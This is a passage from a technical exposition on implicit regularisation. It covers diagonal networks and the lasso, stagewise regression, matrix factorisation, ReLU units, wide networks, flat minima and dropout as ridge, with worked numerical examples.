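*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) covers the cases between the two extremes. When training reaches an exact fit, that fit minimises a penalty that is quadratic for coefficients well below the starting scale and nearly proportional to |w| for coefficients well above it. This penalty is the hyperbolic entropy from the previous section with β = ε/2, so the network reaches the same exact fit as mirror descent with that potential.

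The size of the initial weights can determine whether the model predicts well. Woodworth and colleagues consider problems in which only k of d features matter. With tiny initial weights, on the order of k log d samples are enough for good predictions. With large initial weights, the network still fits the training data perfectly but needs on the order of d samples to predict well. They also find that polynomially large initial weights are enough to get very close to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, but on some problems the initial weights must be exponentially small to get close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

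In *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, Matt and Stöger (2025) write each coefficient as u^D − v^D, where D is the number of layers, and start u^D and v^D at the same value α. The case D = 2 is equivalent to the product form. They find that, for a fixed data set, as α shrinks, the distance between the trained coefficients and the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values falls in proportion to α^(1−ρ) for two layers and to α for three or more. Moving weight to features that this fit drops can reduce the total size of the coefficients it keeps, and ρ is the largest such reduction per unit of weight moved. It is always below 1 if the fit is unique.

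For the sample (2, 1) with outcome 5, the exact fit with the smallest sum of coefficients is (2.5, 0). Adding 1 to the second coefficient lets the first fall by 0.5 while keeping the fit exact, so ρ is 0.5. The unwanted second coefficient at the end of training is then as follows.

| Start α | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.155 | 0.048 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.016 | 0.0007 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016 | 0.000008 |

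With two layers, the error falls very slowly as the initialisation shrinks if ρ is close to 1. With ρ = 0.95, making the error ten times smaller requires an initialisation 10²⁰ times smaller. In Matt and Stöger's experiments with noisy outcomes, ρ was very close to 1, and three or more layers did noticeably better than two. This matters because the lasso is mostly useful for noisy data.

*Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (Wind, Antun and Hansen, 2023) shows that no single convergence rate can hold for all data sets. Such a rate would give an algorithm that solves every such problem to any chosen accuracy, and earlier work had proved that no such algorithm exists. The paper also identifies the solution that training approaches when several exact fits share the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. For a sample with feature values (1,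 1) and outcome 2, any two nonnegative coefficients that add to 2 fit exactly and have the same sum of absolute values. A diagonal network trained from a tiny, equal start approaches the coefficients (1, 1), which is the least sparse of these solutions and the one ridge approaches as its penalty shrinks to zero.

Smaller starting values also make training slower, because u = v = 0 is a saddle point and gradient descent takes longer to leave it when it starts closer. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest starting values that still give good predictions. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard starting values were right at the edge of the ridge-like regime.

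### Depth and unequal starts

With two layers, features can start at different sizes without changing the limit, as long as the ratios between those sizes stay fixed as they shrink to zero. This is because doubling one feature's starting size ε changes log(1/ε) by a fraction that goes to zero as ε does. With three or more layers, different starting sizes can change the limit.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*. When each coefficient is a product of three factors, the time a feature takes to switch on is a distance divided by a speed. The distance depends only on where the feature's factors start, and the speed is the size of g. If the three factors start nearly equal at c, the distance is about 1/c, so halving c doubles the time for the same g. The final fit minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute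 values, each weighted by its distance.

Unequal starting values can therefore change which features training keeps. If the factors of the second coefficient start three times as large as those of the first, the penalty weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/3. With the sample (2, 1) and outcome 5 again, the fit (2.5, 0) has a penalty of 2.5 and the fit (0, 5) has a penalty of 1.67, so training keeps the second feature instead of the first. Random starting values set these weights by chance, whereas a lasso user would have to choose them.

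### Step size and noise

The results so far assume tiny steps and exact gradients. Larger steps change the quantity u² − v², which sets the effective size of the start. One step of size η replaces u by u + ηgv and v by v + ηgu, and multiplying out the squares shows that

new (u² − v²) = old (u² − v²) × (1 − η²g²).

Every step therefore shrinks the effective start, provided ηg is below 1 in size. The reduction is negligible with tiny steps, but it adds up when the steps are large and the gradient stays noisy. If ηg has size 0.1, each step shrinks the effective start by 1%, and 1,000 steps shrink it by a factor of about 23,000.

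Matt and Stöger cite studies in which random label noise, or large steps combined with stochastic gradient descent, acted like a smaller start and so strengthened the preference for a small sum of absolute values. The reduction can differ between features because each has its own g. A feature with a large or noisy gradient gets a smaller effective start, and therefore a heavier penalty.

### Forward stagewise regression and boosting

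Forward stagewise regression is a simpler route to the lasso that statisticians knew long before they studied diagonal networks. It starts with all coefficients at zero. At each step, it finds the feature most correlated with the current residuals (the outcomes minus the fitted values), changes that feature's coefficient by a small fixed amount δ in the direction of the correlation, and updates the residuals.

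In the three-coefficient example with δ = 0.01, the first 200 steps all increase the largest coefficient, from 0 to 2. That feature's correlation with the residuals is then 1, the same as the second feature's, and the steps alternate between the two from there. After 300 steps the coefficients are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, which is the lasso solution with τ = 0.5. The number of steps controls the amount of regularisation, as the penalty does in the lasso and training time does in a diagonal network.

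*Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) compared the lasso with stagewise regression on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features. Over 6,000 stagewise steps, the coefficient paths were nearly identical to the lasso's until late in the fit. On 100 simulated sets of outcomes with 64 features, the two methods predicted almost equally well. Forward selection, which in effect takes the largest possible step for each feature it adds, did slightly worse at its best point and deteriorated faster as it added more features. The resemblance to the lasso therefore depends on taking small steps.

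The methods differ because stagewise regression reduces a positive coefficient only after the feature's correlation with the residuals has become negative, whereas the lasso can reduce one while the correlation is still positive. In the earlier three-feature example, where the third feature is unneeded, stagewise regression raises the third coefficient to 0.5 and leaves it there while the other two grow. When the largest remaining correlation is 0.2, all three stagewise coefficients are 0.5. The lasso gives 0.71, 0.71 and 0.14 at that point, as do the averaged weights of the diagonal network.

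In *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso*, Hastie, Taylor and colleagues (2007) include the negative of each feature as an extra feature, so that all coefficients can be positive. They show that, as the step size shrinks to zero, stagewise regression then becomes a lasso whose coefficients are not allowed to decrease. From any given point, the lasso lowers the training error as fast as possible per unit increase in the sum of absolute coefficients, while stagewise regression lowers it as fast as possible per unit of total coefficient movement.

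The paths coincide if no lasso coefficient ever moves back towards zero. For features scaled to variance 1, this holds for all possible outcomes exactly when, for every subset of the features, the inverse of the correlation matrix is diagonally dominant. This means that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Two features always meet this condition. In the three-feature example, the third row of the inverse is proportional to −0.6, −0.6 and 1, so the condition fails. Berthier's condition for diagonal networks is less strict, which is why the network matched the lasso in that example and stagewise regression did not.

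Boosting builds a prediction by adding many small decision trees, each fitted to the current residuals and multiplied by a small constant. With squared error and tiny steps, this is forward stagewise regression with every possible tree as a feature. Hastie and colleagues prove that the stagewise and lasso paths coincide when the features are step functions of a single variable, as they are for one-split trees on one input. This generally isn't guaranteed for trees on several correlated inputs, so boosting there is closer to the lasso that can't step back than to the ordinary lasso.

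The two paths also end differently when there are more features than samples. The lasso path ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Stagewise regression also ends at an exact fit, but Hastie and colleagues could not find a simple description of that fit.

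## Can the bias of gradient descent in deep networks be written as a penalty on a norm?

In a diagonal network, each coefficient is a product of two trained factors, which biases gradient descent towards coefficients with a small sum of absolute values. Deep networks also multiply weights together, but the weights form whole matrices, usually with a nonlinear function between them. Researchers hoped that gradient descent in these networks minimises some other norm, which would give each type of network its own version of ridge or lasso. This is approximately true of very wide networks, but it fails for products of matrices and even for a single nonlinear unit.

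### Matrix products and the nuclear norm

In matrix factorisation, we write a matrix W as a product W₂W₁ and train the factors rather than W itself. This is a two-layer neural network without nonlinear activation functions. The usual test problem is matrix completion, where we know some entries of a matrix and want to predict the rest. If the factors are large enough to represent any matrix, infinitely many products fit the known entries exactly, and the training procedure determines which one we get.

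The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches space along perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so penalising it applies the lasso to singular values instead of coefficients. Suppose we approximate a fully known matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 by minimising the summed squared error plus 2τ times the nuclear norm. With τ = 0.5, the approximation has singular values 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The rank falls from 3 to 2, just as the lasso drops a feature.

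Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that gradient descent with tiny steps, starting close to zero, converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. In one experiment they tried to recover a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, fewer than its 1,275 distinct entries. Gradient descent on full-size factors recovered it well without a penalty. With 25 measurements recovery was impossible, but the solutions still had a low nuclear norm.

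They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. Commuting symmetric matrices share their eigenvectors, so training that starts from a small multiple of the identity matrix changes only the eigenvalues of W. The problem then reduces to a diagonal network with one coefficient per eigenvalue. In matrix completion the measurement matrices generally don't commute, so the eigenvectors rotate during training and the proof doesn't apply.

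### Why depth matters

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the proof for commuting measurements to products of three or more matrices. In their experiments, they completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, and when few entries were given, three or four factors recovered the matrix much more accurately than two. If the commuting case were typical, the extra factors would have made no difference.

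They also compared the results with the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. With few known entries, the trained products had a higher nuclear norm than this fit but a lower effective rank. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank that equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. With many known entries, all the methods recovered the true matrix, so those experiments can't distinguish a preference for low rank from one for a small nuclear norm.

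The reason is the speed at which singular values grow. Suppose there are N factors, and neighbouring factors start with matching singular values. With tiny steps, a singular value σ of the product changes at rate

N × σ^(2 − 2/N) × g,

where g is the rate at which the loss falls as σ rises. For N = 1 the rate is simply g. For N = 2 it is 2σg, the same as for a small, balanced start in a diagonal network. With more factors the exponent approaches 2, so small singular values grow even more slowly relative to large ones.

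For example, suppose two singular values start at 0.001, and g is always twice as large for one as for the other. When the faster one reaches 1, the slower one is at the following value.

| Number of factors | Slower singular value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.004 |

The result has two sizeable singular values with one factor, but is almost rank one with three. The calculation assumes that the singular vectors have stopped rotating.

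### Learning one rank at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, disproved the conjecture and proposed that gradient descent instead behaves like a greedy procedure. The procedure first trains a rank-one matrix until it stops improving. If a higher rank could lower the loss further, it adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and trains again with rank two, and so on. They prove that gradient descent with tiny steps follows the first stage as its starting point shrinks to zero, provided one direction initially lowers the loss faster than any other. For the later stages they need further technical assumptions.

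Their counterexample is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix whose known entries are 1 at (1,3) and 100 at (1,4) and (2,3), along with their mirror images. The exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2, a nuclear norm of 400 and no entry above 100. In another exact fit, entry (i, j) is the product of the ith and jth values of the vector (1, 100, 1, 100). This matrix has rank 1, but its nuclear norm is 20,002 and four of its entries are 10,000. Gradient descent from an infinitesimally small start converges to this rank-1 matrix, because the first stage already fits every known entry.

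The greedy procedure is easy to follow when we know the whole matrix. If the matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues and we train W = UU' from a tiny multiple of the identity, the eigenvalues of W jump to their full values one at a time, largest first, as the coefficients of a diagonal network do. According to Pesme and Flammarion, researchers have found similar jumps in tensor factorisation, linear networks and two-layer networks with orthogonal inputs, but most of these results need restrictive assumptions about the data or cover only the first jump.

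The link to low rank depends on small initial weights, as the link to the lasso does in diagonal networks. Li and colleagues show that with three or more factors the initial weights can be much larger, so the effect is more likely to appear at the values people use in practice.

### A problem on which every norm grows without bound

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, use one 2 × 2 matrix to rule out every other norm as well as the nuclear norm. Three entries are known: the top-right and bottom-left are 1, and the bottom-right is 0. The top-left entry, x, is missing.

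For any x, the two singular values multiply to 1 and their sum, the nuclear norm, is √(x² + 4).

| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.30, 0.30 | 3.61 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10.10, 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01, 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimising the nuclear norm gives x = 0. Minimising any other norm also keeps x within a bounded range, because the norm of a matrix grows without limit as one of its entries does. Minimising the effective rank would push x to infinity.

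The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two, so every exact fit has determinant x × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. With tiny steps and a balanced start, the determinant of the trained product never changes sign, because a singular value slows down as it approaches zero and can't cross it. If the determinant starts positive, gradient descent can never reach an exact fit, and the product can approach one only as the size of its top-left entry goes to infinity.

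For the determinant to stay positive, the missing entry x times the bottom-right entry must exceed the product of the other two entries. Once all three known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, that product is at least 0.98 and the bottom-right entry is at most 0.01 in size, so x must be at least 98 in size. As the training error goes to zero, x grows without limit, so every norm goes to infinity while the effective rank falls towards 1.

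With standard random starting values, however small, the determinant is positive with probability one half, and the argument doesn't apply if it starts negative. Razin and Cohen prove that the training error goes to zero for two factors that start at a multiple of the identity, and they observe the same in experiments with other starting values and depths.

The example does not require the bottom-right entry to be exactly 0. If it is 0.1, the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 0.1 and a norm of 2. Gradient descent from a positive determinant can only end at x = 10 or more, where the norm is at least 10.1.

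Razin and Cohen conclude that low rank is a better description than any norm, and in their experiments gradient descent on tensor factorisations also tended to find low-rank solutions. But rank only approximately describes a greedy process, which need not find the exact fit of lowest rank. Berthier wrote in 2026 that we still don't know how to describe the implicit regularisation of networks more complex than diagonal ones. He hopes that studying how training progresses will explain why matrix factorisation departs from the nuclear norm.

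### A single ReLU unit

Nonlinear networks cause a more basic problem. The most common nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) studies a model with one such unit, ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d), trained on squared error with tiny gradient descent steps from zero weights.

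Their example has three samples, with feature values (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) and outcomes 16, 18 and 0. Any weights (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit all three samples exactly, because the third sample's score, γ(s − 1), is never positive and the model therefore predicts 0. The smallest-norm fit has s = 0, but the fit that training reaches depends on γ.

| γ | Third weight after training |
|---|---|
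| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

The second weight rises at first and later falls to −1. While it is positive, the third sample has a positive score and an outcome of 0, so its error pushes the second and third weights down. Once the score turns negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so the sample has no error and its gradient is zero. The third weight then stops changing. A larger γ makes the early push stronger.

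Suppose some function R of the weights describes the bias, so that training always ends at an exact fit with the lowest possible R. The weights (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit the data for every γ, so R must take the same lowest value at all four endpoints in the table. Rotating the training samples rotates the trained weights, and scaling the outcomes scales them, so these ties connect weights of every direction and size. Vardi and Shamir show that R must therefore be constant everywhere except possibly at zero, which means it cannot favour any nonzero weights over others.

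Their result rules out only a function of the weights alone that describes the bias exactly for every data set. If the function may depend on the data, one always exists, because we can define it as 0 at the solution that training finds and 1 everywhere else. That function explains nothing, so a useful one would have to depend on the data in some simple way.

A norm also describes the bias approximately. With a ReLU, the distance from the current weights to any exact fit never increases during training. If training starts from zero, the final weights are therefore no further from the smallest-norm fit than zero is, so their norm is at most twice the smallest possible. In the example, even for γ = 5, the norm of the trained weights is less than 0.1% above the minimum.

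The flat part of the ReLU causes the failure. If the function always increases, like a "leaky" ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs, each outcome determines its sample's score exactly. The exact fits are then the same as in a linear regression, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

Vardi and Shamir also consider a ReLU unit followed by a trained output weight v. Gradient descent with tiny steps and vanishingly small initial weights makes v equal to the norm of the unit's other weights. They show that the penalty R must be constant among weights with this property, so it can't favour some of them over others, for example for having a smaller norm or being sparser. This result relies on an assumption about where training ends, which they support with simulations but do not prove.

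### Can a penalty explain why stochastic gradient descent predicts well?

Even if no penalty describes the solution exactly, an approximate preference for solutions with a small penalty might explain why stochastic gradient descent predicts well on new data. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, test this idea in stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss on each sample is a convex function of the weights. In this setting, one-pass stochastic gradient descent with a suitable step size and averaged weights is known to have an expected excess loss of at most order 1/√n after n samples. Minimising the training loss alone can give poor predictions on new data, but adding a ridge penalty prevents this.

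They first show that no single penalty describes stochastic gradient descent on all problems. Their construction starts from a loss with two weights, equal to half the smallest value over a ≥ 0 of

(w₁ − a)² + (w₁ − a)(w₂ − 1) + (w₂ − 1)².

The loss is zero at every point (a, 1) with a ≥ 0, and the closest of these to the start at (0, 0) is (0, 1). But the middle term couples the two weights, so gradient descent moves right as well as up, and with tiny steps it ends at (0.19, 1). Without the middle term it would end at (0, 1), although both points minimise the loss with or without that term. No strongly convex penalty, such as ridge, can explain both results, because it would have to be equal at the two points and would then be lower somewhere between them. Dauber and colleagues extend the argument to every penalty that satisfies a mild continuity condition and isn't constant away from zero.

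Dauber and colleagues show that even a penalty that depends on the data distribution cannot explain the results if it is strongly convex and the number of weights exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. They construct a distribution on which, with probability at least 0.1, some other weights have no higher training loss than the solution found by training and a clearly lower penalty.

For arbitrary penalties they prove a weaker result. They consider all the weights whose training loss and penalty are both no higher than those of the solution found. On their problem, this set is often so large that choosing from it by training loss could overfit on some other convex problem. The penalty alone therefore can't guarantee good predictions, although it might when combined with facts about the particular problem. The result relies on specially constructed problems with many weights. It can't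 hold when samples far outnumber weights, because training loss and expected loss are then close for all weights of bounded size.

Stability offers an explanation that does not need a penalty. Two runs of stochastic gradient descent that use the same sample order, on training sets that differ in a single sample, can move apart only when that sample comes up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard bound for convex, smooth losses with slope at most L. Replacing one of n samples changes the expected loss on any point by at most 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes. One pass over 10,000 samples with a step size of 0.01 gives 0.02L². Smaller steps and earlier stopping both lower the bound, as one would expect of regularisation, but the bound does not identify a preferred solution. Dauber and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are stable, so an algorithm can be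 stable even when no penalty accounts for its predictions.

Later work on the same setting covers what happens without this protection. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that stochastic gradient descent can overfit quickly once it reuses samples. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) concerns problems on which every minimiser of the training loss can predict badly.

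### Very wide networks

A network's bias becomes ridge-like again when its weights barely move during training. Width can cause this. Take a single coefficient w that m hidden units share, so that

w = (u₁v₁ + … + u_m v_m)/√m.

Let every u and v start at 1 or −1, with half of the products equal to 1 and half to −1, so that w starts at zero. With tiny steps, w then changes at rate

2√(1 + w²/m) × g.

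If m is much larger than w², this is almost exactly 2g, which is plain gradient descent at twice the speed. The table below compares widths as w grows from 0 to 3.

| Units m | Increase in the multiplier of g | Growth of the weights that grow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135% | 111% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 1.5% |

The multiplier has the same form as in a diagonal network with large starting weights, so in this model extra width acts like larger starting weights. This is because the required change in the output is spread over many units, so each has to change very little.

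The same reasoning works for nonlinear networks. If the weights hardly move, the network's output is close to its starting output plus the sum, over all weights, of the change in each weight times the output's initial slope with respect to that weight. This approximation is a linear model whose features are the slopes, one per weight. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their slopes for each weight and adding up the products. The kernel regime is the range of widths and starting scales in which the approximation is accurate.

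In this regime the results for linear least squares carry over, with eigenvalues that come from the slopes. Early stopping therefore again resembles ridge without matching it exactly. Training to convergence gives the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weight changes, so the norm penalty is on the distance from the starting weights, not on the size of the weights.

But the slopes stay fixed, so the network can't learn new features or favour low-rank solutions. Li and colleagues note that starting values large enough to cause this "lazy training" can reduce test accuracy. Because standard starting values can be at the edge of this regime, practical networks may be neither clearly ridge-like nor clearly sparse.

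### Flat minima and large steps

Flatness is another alternative to norms. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights move slightly, and flat if it rises slowly. According to an old argument, solutions that predict badly tend to be sharp, and the noise in small-batch training keeps gradient descent from settling in sharp minima. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as a possible explanation. But Arora and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent with little or no noise can also find solutions that predict well, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

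Large steps favour flat minima even without noise. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of size η multiplies the distance to it by 1 − ηh, so gradient descent can settle there only if h is at most 2/η. For a coefficient w = uv on a feature with variance 1, the curvature at an exact fit is u² + v². The factors (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give w = 1, but their curvatures are 2 and 100. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first pair but not the second. For a single coefficient, a large step therefore caps u² + v², much as a ridge penalty on u and v would. The two pairs make identical predictions, so the flatness of a minimum can't by itself determine how well a model predicts.

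With several features, the flattest solution can differ from both the ridge and the lasso solutions. For the sample with feature values (2, 1) and outcome 5, the curvature at an exact fit is 4(u₁² + v₁²) + u₂² + v₂². The lowest curvature for given coefficients is therefore 8|w₁| + 2|w₂|, which is a lasso penalty with four times as much weight on the first feature as on the second.

| Coefficients | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Lowest curvature | Largest stable step |
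|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 2.5, 0 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0, 5 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 0.20 |

The flattest exact fit is (0, 5), which has larger L1 and L2 norms than the ridge limit (2, 1) and the lasso limit (2.5, 0). With a step size of 0.15, training can't settle at either limit. The curvature only rules out solutions, so we can't tell from it whether training from a small start would reach (0, 5) or fail to converge.

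## What penalty does dropout put on a linear or logistic model?

Dropout on the input features of a linear regression is exactly equivalent to ridge on standardised features if we average the training loss over all random masks. For logistic regression the match is only approximate, and it is poor when the coefficients are large. Training draws one random mask at a time, so it may not reach the exact coefficients that minimise the averaged loss.

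### The averaged squared loss

At each training step, dropout keeps a feature value xⱼ with probability q and divides it by q, and otherwise replaces it with zero. The average of the noisy value is still xⱼ, and its variance is xⱼ²/q − xⱼ², or (1/q − 1)xⱼ². The masks of different features are independent, so their variances add up. The expected squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance. For one sample, the loss averaged over masks is therefore

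(y − prediction)² + (1/q − 1) × (w₁²x₁² + … + w_d²x_d²).

Summing over the n samples gives the squared training error plus the dropout penalty,

(1/q − 1) × (D₁w₁² + … + D_d w_d²),

where Dⱼ is the sum of the squared values of feature j. These sums are the diagonal entries of X'X. Writing Diag(X'X) for the matrix that keeps only this diagonal, the minimiser is

(X'X + (1/q − 1)Diag(X'X))⁻¹X'y.

If every feature has mean zero and variance 1, each Dⱼ equals n, and this is the ridge solution with λ = 1/q − 1. Every positive λ corresponds to some keep probability q. For example, q = 0.9 gives λ = 0.11, q = 0.8 gives λ = 0.25 and q = 0.5 gives λ = 1.

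Nitish Srivastava and colleagues made this calculation in their 2014 paper on dropout. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) derives the same formula by finding the coefficients that minimise squared error under the worst of a family of random multiplicative errors in the features. The worst case is dropout noise.

Dropout penalises features with larger values more heavily, because its noise is proportional to the feature value. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, recall that adding noise of the same variance to every feature value instead gives ordinary ridge, with λ equal to that variance.

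### Two examples with q = 0.5

In the three-coefficient example, the features are orthonormal, so the shrinkage factor 1/(1 + λ) equals q. With q = 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1, dropout turns 3, 1 and 0.2 into 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the same as ridge.

For two standardised features with correlation 0.9, the correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so the shrinkage factors are 1.9/2.9 = 0.655 for the common part and 0.1/1.1 = 0.091 for the contrast. Least-squares coefficients of 3 and 1 have a common part of 2 and a contrast of 1. Dropout shrinks them to 1.40 and 1.22, which reduces the difference between them from 2 to 0.18.

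We can see why if we skip the division by q during training and multiply the finished coefficients by q instead, which gives the same result in a linear model. *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) shows that training without the division amounts to least squares with the off-diagonal entries of X'X multiplied by q. In the example, this reduces the correlation used in the fit from 0.9 to 0.45 and gives coefficients of 2.80 and 2.44, which the final multiplication halves. As q falls towards zero, the correlation has less and less effect on the fit, and each coefficient, before the final multiplication, tends to its value in a regression on that feature alone, here 3.9 and 3.7.

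The opposite extreme is a set of identical features. With q = 0.5, a single standardised feature keeps half of its least-squares effect on the prediction. Ten copies together keep 10/11, or 91%, and 100 copies keep 99%, because a random mask rarely removes nearly all of them. Ridge shrinks the same features by exactly the same amount, which fits Hastie's description of features that share the predictive burden.

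### Where dropout differs from ordinary ridge

The effect of dropout does not depend on the units of the features. Suppose we divide the first feature of the three-coefficient example by 10. Its least-squares coefficient rises from 3 to 30 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.01. Dropout with q = 0.5 still halves the coefficient, to 15, so the predictions are the same as before the rescaling. Ridge with λ = 1 now multiplies the coefficient by 0.01/1.01, which removes 99% of the feature's effect. In practice this difference often disappears, because most people standardise the features before using ridge. Wager and colleagues note that glmnet, a widely used penalised regression package, standardises them by default.

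Ridge and dropout also differ when there are more features than samples. For a single sample with feature values (2, 1) and outcome 5, the ridge coefficients tend to (2, 1) as the penalty vanishes. The dropout coefficients tend to (1.25, 2.5) as q approaches 1. Dropout gives the smaller feature the larger coefficient, so that each feature contributes 2.5 to the prediction. For any q below 1, dropout does not fit the outcome exactly, and neither does ridge for any positive λ. With q = 0.5, dropout predicts 3.33 instead of 5.

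With q fixed, the shrinkage doesn't fade as the sample grows, because the squared training error and the dropout penalty are both sums over the samples. Ridge with a fixed λ does the same when we average the training error, as here, but people normally choose a smaller λ for a larger sample. In the Gaussian setting of Bandeira and colleagues, the best λ is σ²/(nc²). If σ² is 10 times c², the best λ is 0.1 for 100 samples and 0.001 for 10,000, so the matching keep probability rises from 0.91 to 0.999. Leaving q at 0.5 would regularise the model far too heavily on the larger sample.

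Clara and colleagues make the same point with orthogonal features. If dropout neither divides by q nor multiplies by q at the end, it gives exactly the least-squares coefficients, whose error goes to zero as n grows. With either step, every coefficient stays at about q times its true value. In the three-coefficient example with q = 0.5, this leaves a total squared bias of 2.51 regardless of sample size.

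### Why dropout is not a lasso

Dropout sets feature values to zero during training, but it doesn't set coefficients to zero. Its solution, like that of gradient descent after a fixed number of steps, is a linear function of the training outcomes, so coefficients generally don't stay at zero when the outcomes change. Lowering q to 0.1 in the three-coefficient example gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02, still in the ratio 15 to 5 to 1, whereas the lasso with τ = 0.5 sets the smallest to zero.

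Sparse coefficients require an additional penalty. *DropLasso* (2018), a method for single-cell gene-expression data, combines dropout with a penalty on the coefficients' absolute values. With squared error and features of equal norm, it is equivalent to the elastic net, which combines ridge and lasso penalties, and dropout supplies the ridge part.

### The approximate penalty in logistic regression

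For a label y of +1 or −1, we can write the logistic loss as

A(score) − y × score/2, where A(score) = log(exp(score/2) + exp(−score/2)).

Dropout leaves the average score unchanged, so the second term has the same average with or without dropout. The dropout penalty for a sample is therefore the average of A over the noisy scores minus A at the original score. This penalty doesn't depend on the label, and it is never negative because A is convex.

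A has no simple average over the masks, so Wager and colleagues approximate it by a quadratic around the original score. If p is the model's predicted probability of the label +1, the curvature of A is p(1 − p), and the penalty for one sample is about

½ × p(1 − p) × (1/q − 1) × (w₁²x₁² + … + w_d²x_d²).

Unlike the linear regression penalty, the logistic penalty includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so confident predictions make the penalty lighter.

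Dropout's penalty weights wⱼ² in proportion to the sum of p(1 − p)xⱼ² over the samples. At the true coefficients, this sum divided by n estimates the jth diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each coefficient. Dropout is therefore approximately an ℓ2 penalty applied after rescaling the features to carry equal information. In linear regression the curvature of the loss is constant, so the rescaling reduces to standardising the features.

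Wager and colleagues also connect dropout to the optimiser AdaGrad. Each step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus an ℓ2 penalty on the distance moved. If the dropout penalty replaces the ℓ2 penalty, each coefficient's step is divided by its accumulated curvature. Near the true coefficients, the accumulated curvature and AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients both estimate the Fisher information. However, AdaGrad divides by the square root of its sum, so it takes larger steps.

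### Rare features and text classification

A sample adds nothing to the penalty on wⱼ if its value of feature j is zero, so dropout penalises rare features lightly, such as words that occur in few documents. Suppose one word occurs in 1% of documents, and the model predicts the label with probability 0.95 whenever it does. Another occurs in half of all documents, and there the model gives each label probability 0.5. The penalty weight on the common word is then about 260 times the weight on the rare one. Frequency accounts for a factor of 50, which ridge would also give if the features were first scaled to equal average squares. The remaining factor of about 5 comes from the model's confidence, which depends on the fitted weights, so no fixed rescaling of the features can reproduce it.

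Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 informative features, each active in 4% of samples, and 1,000 irrelevant features that were always active. They scaled all features to have the same average square so that standardising could not explain any advantage of dropout. With 75 training samples and both methods tuned, dropout correctly classified 73% of the test samples that had active informative features, compared with 66% for the ℓ2 penalty. Over all test samples, accuracy was 55% and 53%, because four out of five samples contained no signal.

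The design suited dropout because the informative features came in groups of ten that were always active together and pointed to the same label, so the model could be confident whenever they appeared. Wager and colleagues say that dropout rewards only rare features of this kind, not every rare feature that helps predict the label.

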